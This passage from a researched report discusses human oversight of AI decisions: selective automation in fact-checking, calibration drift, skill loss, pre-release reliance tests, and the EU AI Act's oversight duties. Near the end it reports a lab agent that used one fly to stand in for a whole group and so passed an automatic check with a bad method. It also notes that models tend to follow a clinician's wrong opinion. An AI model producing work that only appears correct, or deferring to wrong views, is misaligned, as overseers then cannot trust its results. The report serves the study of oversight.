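The loss of effort was too small to justify hiding the AI's confidence to keep people working. Suppose half of the statements have a probability of 24% and half have 81%. If people see the separate figures, they are right about 76% of the time. If they see only the average, 52.5%, they work harder but are right only about 63% of the time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, however, seemed to do slightly better with a less accurate AI, so whether to hide the confidence may depend on how sharply people cut their effort in a particular job.

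The larger problem was that people overrated their own judgement. When they called a statement definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that perfect use of the available information would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have produced 1.7 points of that gain, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have produced only 0.1. These estimates rest on extra assumptions, including that everyone combines information in the same way.

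The explanation may not apply to professionals. An earlier study by Agarwal and other co-authors found the opposite in radiologists, who judged their own ability fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. A hospital and a fact-checking website could therefore both see people underuse AI advice but need different training to correct it.

### A better AI on the same task

Because *V*(*x*) describes people rather than a particular AI, Agarwal and colleagues could predict what would happen with a newer model. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of 5,000 statements.

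| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything with the AI's probability | Best mixed design | Cases left to people in the mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without web access | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

Letting people make the final decision was slightly more accurate than full automation with GPT-4o, but is 3.4 points less accurate with Sol. A better AI still helps the people who use it, since a 13-point gain in system accuracy raises joint accuracy by about nine points.

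The best mixed design still gives about one case in seven to a person, yet it beats full automation by less than half a point. Most of these cases are close to the cutoff, where a person is only slightly more likely than the AI to be right. An employer would have to decide whether such a small gain is worth the wages.

These predictions haven't been tested with new participants, and they assume that people would respond to a given probability from Sol exactly as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. This assumption may make the mixed design look better than it is, because a person with a search engine may also be unable to settle the statements that Sol can't settle with a web search. Sol's accuracy is probably higher than the table suggests. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 involved statements whose official answer was wrong or ambiguous.

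### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Selective automation depends on the AI's confidence, which may be badly calibrated on new kinds of cases. The fact-checking experiment couldn't test this because Agarwal and colleagues drew its statements from the same database they used to calibrate GPT-4o, a set of nearly 42,000 statements with known answers.

There is good evidence of this danger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2024 in which language models mostly stated confidence of 80% to 100% whether or not they were right. Newer models may do better, but a designer has to check this on the cases the system will decide. It is less clear how much harm poor calibration does in a selectively automated system, since the fact-checking experiment used only calibrated figures.

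Suppose a hospital lets an AI decide, without human review, every scan on which its confidence is at least 90%, and the AI is right on 95 of every 100 of these scans. The hospital then buys a new scanner. The AI's confidence stays just as high, but it is now right on only 80 of every 100, so it makes four times as many errors.

Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can recalibrate an AI if conditions change slowly. But designers need the correct answers for recent cases, and a hospital may no longer collect these once it has automated the cases where the AI is confident. Experts could check a random 100 of the automated scans each month. They would expect to find about five errors in a normal month and about 20 after the change, so the hospital would probably notice the problem within a month.

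### What the person knows and the AI doesn't

The fact-checking experiment directly supports the claim that people can have information the AI lacks. When GPT-4o could not determine whether a statement was true, people were right 62% of the time. Their judgements were also only weakly correlated with the AI's after the researchers controlled for whether the statement was true.

This advantage can disappear as AI improves. People could search the web, while GPT-4o could not. Even without web access, Sol was accurate enough that adding people in the best mixed design would raise accuracy by only about 0.7 points, compared with more than two points with GPT-4o.

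Having information the AI lacks doesn't mean a person should decide every case. When the AI's probability was 81%, people introduced more errors than they corrected.

In medicine, the dispute is over whether AI or doctors get better information from patients. Wachter cites an Oxford study in which an AI diagnosed cases much less accurately when laypeople described them than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing someone else's illness, and that some understated important details, reporting "the worst headache" of a patient's life as merely a bad one. In another experiment they cite, expert physicians rated how well Google's diagnostic AI and human doctors drew out the complaints of actors playing patients. The ratings were favourable 97% of the time for the AI and 50% for the doctors. But actors have a prepared story,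 and a confused or frightened patient may be harder to question.

If a doctor knows something important that the AI doesn't, the doctor can also tell the AI and let it reconsider. It would be safer to tell it only the fact, such as a recent fall, because language models tend to follow a clinician's opinion even when it is wrong.

### Decisions that people want a human to make

Some objections to automation don't depend on accuracy. In an article described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that clinicians must still be accountable for treatment decisions because AI can't accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the American Medical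 Association takes a similar position in a framework published in August 2026. Wachter agrees with Emanuel that doctors may sometimes get in the way, but thinks patients will still value what doctors do beyond diagnosing and choosing a treatment.

These arguments are about values, so an experiment on accuracy can't settle them, but it can measure how many errors human decisions add. With Sol, having people decide every statement would lead to about 34 more errors per 1,000 statements than letting the AI decide. Many people might accept those extra errors for prison sentences but not for checking facts in an encyclopedia.

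The argument for involving a person is also stronger for some parts of a decision than for others. A cancer diagnosis is either right or wrong, but the decision to accept a risky operation for a chance of living longer depends partly on what the patient wants. A hospital could automate the diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the patient and the doctor.

When a person must decide every case, the fact-checking experiment suggests showing them either the AI's probability or a simple three-level signal, which did just as well.

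### The people left with the hard cases

Selective automation also changes the work left for people. A radiologist who used to read 100 scans a day, 80 of them easy, might now read only the 20 hard ones, or spend the whole day on hard ones from several hospitals. That could be more tiring, and a radiologist who rarely sees a normal scan may become worse at recognising an abnormal one.

The evidence for lost skill is suggestive. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors performing colonoscopies in clinics that had introduced AI. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not clearly fall. Research on pilots is better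 established. Automation left their manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

Neither example tests selective automation, because the doctors and pilots were using automation, not handling only the cases it couldn't. The fact-checkers did handle such cases, and were about as accurate on them as predicted from the first stage, but their sessions lasted under an hour, too short to show what happens over years. The *JAMA* essay uses the same worry to support the opposite conclusion. If doctors lose skill by relying on AI, the AI's lead over them will grow, and there will be less reason to keep them involved.

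An employer who wants to preserve people's skills can keep sending them some of the easy cases. Giving people a random 5% of the cases that the AI would otherwise decide would cause about two more errors per 1,000 statements, based on Agarwal and colleagues' figures for Sol. Those cases would also help the employer check whether the AI's confidence was still accurate.

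## Testing reliance before release, and what EU law asks of designers

Published experiments can suggest which designs are worth trying, but a hospital has to test a particular AI system with its own doctors to learn how they will use it on a busy shift. European law will add another reason to test, because from December 2027 developers of many high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

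### Why a laboratory result may not carry over

Most of the experiments described so far differ from real work in several ways. Many participants were students or online workers. Researchers often simulated the AI, chose its mistakes and made it err far more often than most working systems do, in some cases half the time. Participants judged one case after another with no colleagues to ask, no other duties and little to lose.

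These conditions distort the results in different directions. Frequent errors probably make people look more careful than they would be at work, and so does having nothing else to do, as in the 1993 flight-simulator experiment. Inexperience probably makes them look less careful, since wrong advice swayed inexperienced radiologists much more than very experienced ones. Nobody can therefore correct a laboratory figure by adding or subtracting a few points.

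Testing an AI at an unrealistic error rate can reverse the test's conclusion. Suppose an AI is right 98% of the time at work, and doctors accept 99% of its right advice. In a test where the AI is wrong in one case out of five, the doctors correct 60% of its errors. If they corrected the same share at work, joint accuracy would be 98.2%, slightly better than the AI alone. But doctors who meet an error only once in 50 cases may stop looking for errors. If they corrected only 20%, joint accuracy would be 97.4%, worse than the AI alone.

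Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to the standard experiment, in which a doctor sees the AI's answer and accepts or rejects it. Doctors use real tools in more varied ways. They may follow only part of a treatment recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. An alert that helped in an experiment is useless if the hospital's software displays it after the doctor has ordered the treatment. An explanation that doesn't improve diagnosis may still help a doctor talk to a patient or justify a decision to colleagues.

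Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that a wrong diagnosis from an AI could lead a doctor to order another test or an early follow-up, which might improve the outcome. An experiment that ends with the diagnosis would count only the mistake. The criticism is fair, but a false all-clear gives nobody a reason to order a test, and unnecessary tests have their own risks. The paper contains no new data, so it doesn't establish how often standard experiments give misleading results. They would keep reliance measures but apply them within ordinary work, for example by having radiologists write a diagnosis in their own words instead of clicking "accept" or "reject".

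An employer's influence is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Job-centre staff could officially override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some managers discouraged or banned this. The paper also describes a European Commission study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

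### What a pre-release test would contain

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably asks whether the police were still exercising their own judgment. An agreement rate alone can't answer that. A pre-release test needs three results on the same kinds of case:

- People working alone, to find out whether the AI helps them.
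- The AI working alone, to find out whether people improve on it.
- People working with the AI, with separate figures for right and wrong advice.

The participants should be the people who will use the system, working with their usual deadlines, other duties and access to colleagues. Developers should randomly choose which cases people judge without the AI, so that one condition doesn't end up with the easier cases. Testing the AI alone requires no participants, yet most experiments in the 2026 meta-analysis left it out.

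Collecting enough mistakes is much harder. At a 2% error rate, a test needs about 5,000 decisions to produce 100 errors. If people correct half of them, the measured correction rate still has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. To compare two interfaces, a developer needs about 390 errors for each one to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correction rate from 50% to 60%.

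| AI's error rate | Decisions for 100 wrong cases | Working time at 3 minutes each | Decisions to compare two interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 500 | 25 hours | 3,900 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 100 hours | 15,600 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 250 hours | 39,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 500 hours | 78,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every decision as independent. A careless doctor is likely to miss many errors, so 50 doctors who see two errors each provide better evidence than five who see 20 each.

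Planting errors produces more wrong cases, but planting too many makes the error rate unrealistic again. A developer could divide the test into two parts, in which participants first work for several weeks with an error rate close to the real one, then judge a short series of cases with many planted errors. If doctors catch 30% of errors in the long part and 70% in the short one, they can recognise the errors but have stopped looking for them, so accountability or continuing to plant errors might help. A few dozen errors in the long part are enough to detect a gap that wide. If doctors catch 30% in both parts, they need better information or training, and the hospital shouldn't depend on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

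The planted cases should be copies of old ones with known answers, so that no patient's treatment depends on them. Security screeners already work with a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one. The EDPS recommends it for keeping people attentive but gives no figures on how well it works. A hospital could use the same method to keep measuring reliance after release. The feedback itself may make people more careful, so a hospital that stops planting cases after the test shouldn't expect the same results.

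### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and much of it concerns systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's online guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people for credit. The law distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

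Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
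- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so what they require depends on the system. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for purposes such as policing and border control.

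Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that makes its staff ask permission for every override would struggle to argue that those staff have the necessary authority.

Neither article applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the law lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, confirms these dates.

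The delay came about partly because official technical standards were late. The law presumes that a system complies if it meets these standards, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Providers therefore have no official standard for effective oversight, although they can consult guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

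### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias the AI Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law assigns responsibility for it badly. The explicit duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But the deployer controls other causes, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should share the duty under Article 26, although that article doesn't mention automation bias.

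Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will only add a warning to the instructions. In the recruitment experiment described earlier, such a warning led people to check more but did not clearly improve their choices. By contrast, a lighter workload may reduce automation bias without making people more aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read the requirement for *effective* oversight as a duty to take measures that work, and they want future standards to refer to the latest research.

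Article 14 has no matching duty to prevent underreliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest this may reflect a choice to tolerate some human mistakes to keep people in charge. They warn that it could also encourage providers to design systems that people override too often. Suppose an AI assesses 95 of 100 loan applications correctly. If a warning leads staff to correct two more of its errors but reject six more of its right answers, four more applicants receive a wrong decision.

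A breach would also be hard to prove. One wrong decision can't establish automation bias, because the person might have made the same mistake without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs of inattention in the records, such as cases approved within seconds. Sometimes people disagree about the right answer. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a provider considers a hiring system fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. An employer then invites three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. The employer may still judge the selection fair, since the gap is only one person. Seeded errors could show how often staff miss clear mistakes, but they couldn't settle a dispute about fairness.

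Article 14 may not apply to some systems, because providers can decide for themselves that a system poses no significant risk if it meets certain conditions. One condition covers certain systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still rely too much on such a system. The Spanish criminal-case experiment supports their objection, since many participants gave up a correct first judgement after seeing the AI's wrong one.

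Complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee that a decision counts as human under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court asked whether the final decision on a loan depended decisively on an automated score. A bank employee's formal power to decide otherwise was not enough to make the decision human.

### What makes oversight effective

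In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold. Standards bodies and courts could use this definition. The table matches each condition with a failure the EDPS describes and a way to test for it.

| Condition | Meaning | Example of failure | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
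| Causal power | The person can change the system or its effects | Managers discouraged overrides in Polish job centres | Whether staff can override without permission |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to recognise a risk and respond | Basque police and judges reportedly lacked training in a domestic-violence risk score | Share of planted errors caught |
| Self-control | The person can stay attentive and act on a decision | A safety driver was watching television when a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Errors caught at the end of a shift |
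| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | Australian welfare staff had targets for the volume of debt notices | Errors caught under the employer's real targets |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. This makes the complaint about "moral crumple zones" more precise, because it implies that someone who lacks the power or knowledge to prevent a failure isn't responsible for it, whatever their job title. Article 14 largely covers these three conditions but contains little about intentions. It requires people to understand the system's output but doesn't mention its input. A doctor could interpret a risk score perfectly and not know that a nurse had entered the wrong blood pressure. The four conditions are general, and Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough in a particular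 job.

Regulators also need a way to check compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether staff have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, but a company could tick every box while its staff miss most of the AI's errors. An experiment measures whether staff catch errors, but it requires expertise that small companies may lack, and its results may not apply to another workplace or a later version of the system.

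Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. Waiting for an unclear result may be too late, because a checklist can give a clear one even when oversight is poor. It would be safer to require experiments wherever an undetected error could do serious harm. Langer and colleagues also warn that companies could justify almost any design in hindsight, so developers should set the pass mark before they see the results.

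### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent receives a goal, makes a plan and carries it out using other software. The person overseeing it has to review a chain of actions, some of which may already have had consequences. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a biology laboratory to explain why this is difficult.

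The first problem is length. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. Long tasks also give agents more chances to make errors. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never corrects its own mistakes, will complete 50 steps without an error about 60% of the time.

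Checking only the final answer can miss a bad method. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer passed the automatic check. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

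Passi and Singh argue that companies rely too much on pause buttons and approval requests, which are useless unless the person knows what the agent has done and when to stop it. The same objection applies to the stop button in Article 14. Passi and Singh recommend that people also set limits before an agent starts and monitor the most important signs while it works. Their fieldwork didn't compare designs, so it is uncertain how well the measures from earlier sections would work with agents, but most can be adapted.

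People who delegate a whole task can't easily do it themselves first, as a judgement-first system would require, but they can write down in advance which method the agent should use and what a plausible result would look like. One researcher in the laboratory knew that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a simple graph of leg positions could reveal whether the analysis was using the right data. The graph wouldn't catch every mistake, because labels shifted by one video frame could still look plausible.

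Explanations are still useful if they make the work easier to check. An agent's own account of its reasoning may be incomplete or wrong, so Passi and Singh suggest letting people click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Performance feedback also has to cover the method, because recording the fruit-fly task as a success would have encouraged the biologists to trust a bad shortcut.

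Selective automation can depend on how much harm an action could do. An agent might read files freely but need approval to delete them or spend money. Too many approval requests would encourage reviewers to approve carelessly. Holding reviewers accountable is reasonable only if their employer gives them time, access to the records and the authority to stop the agent or make it repeat the work.

An employer can also plant a known shortcut in a copy of an old log and check whether reviewers find it. Without planted errors, testing reviewers on agent logs would take far longer than testing them on single recommendations. If 2% of an agent's runs contain a serious error and each log takes half an hour to read, reviewers would need 2,500 hours to see 100 faulty runs.
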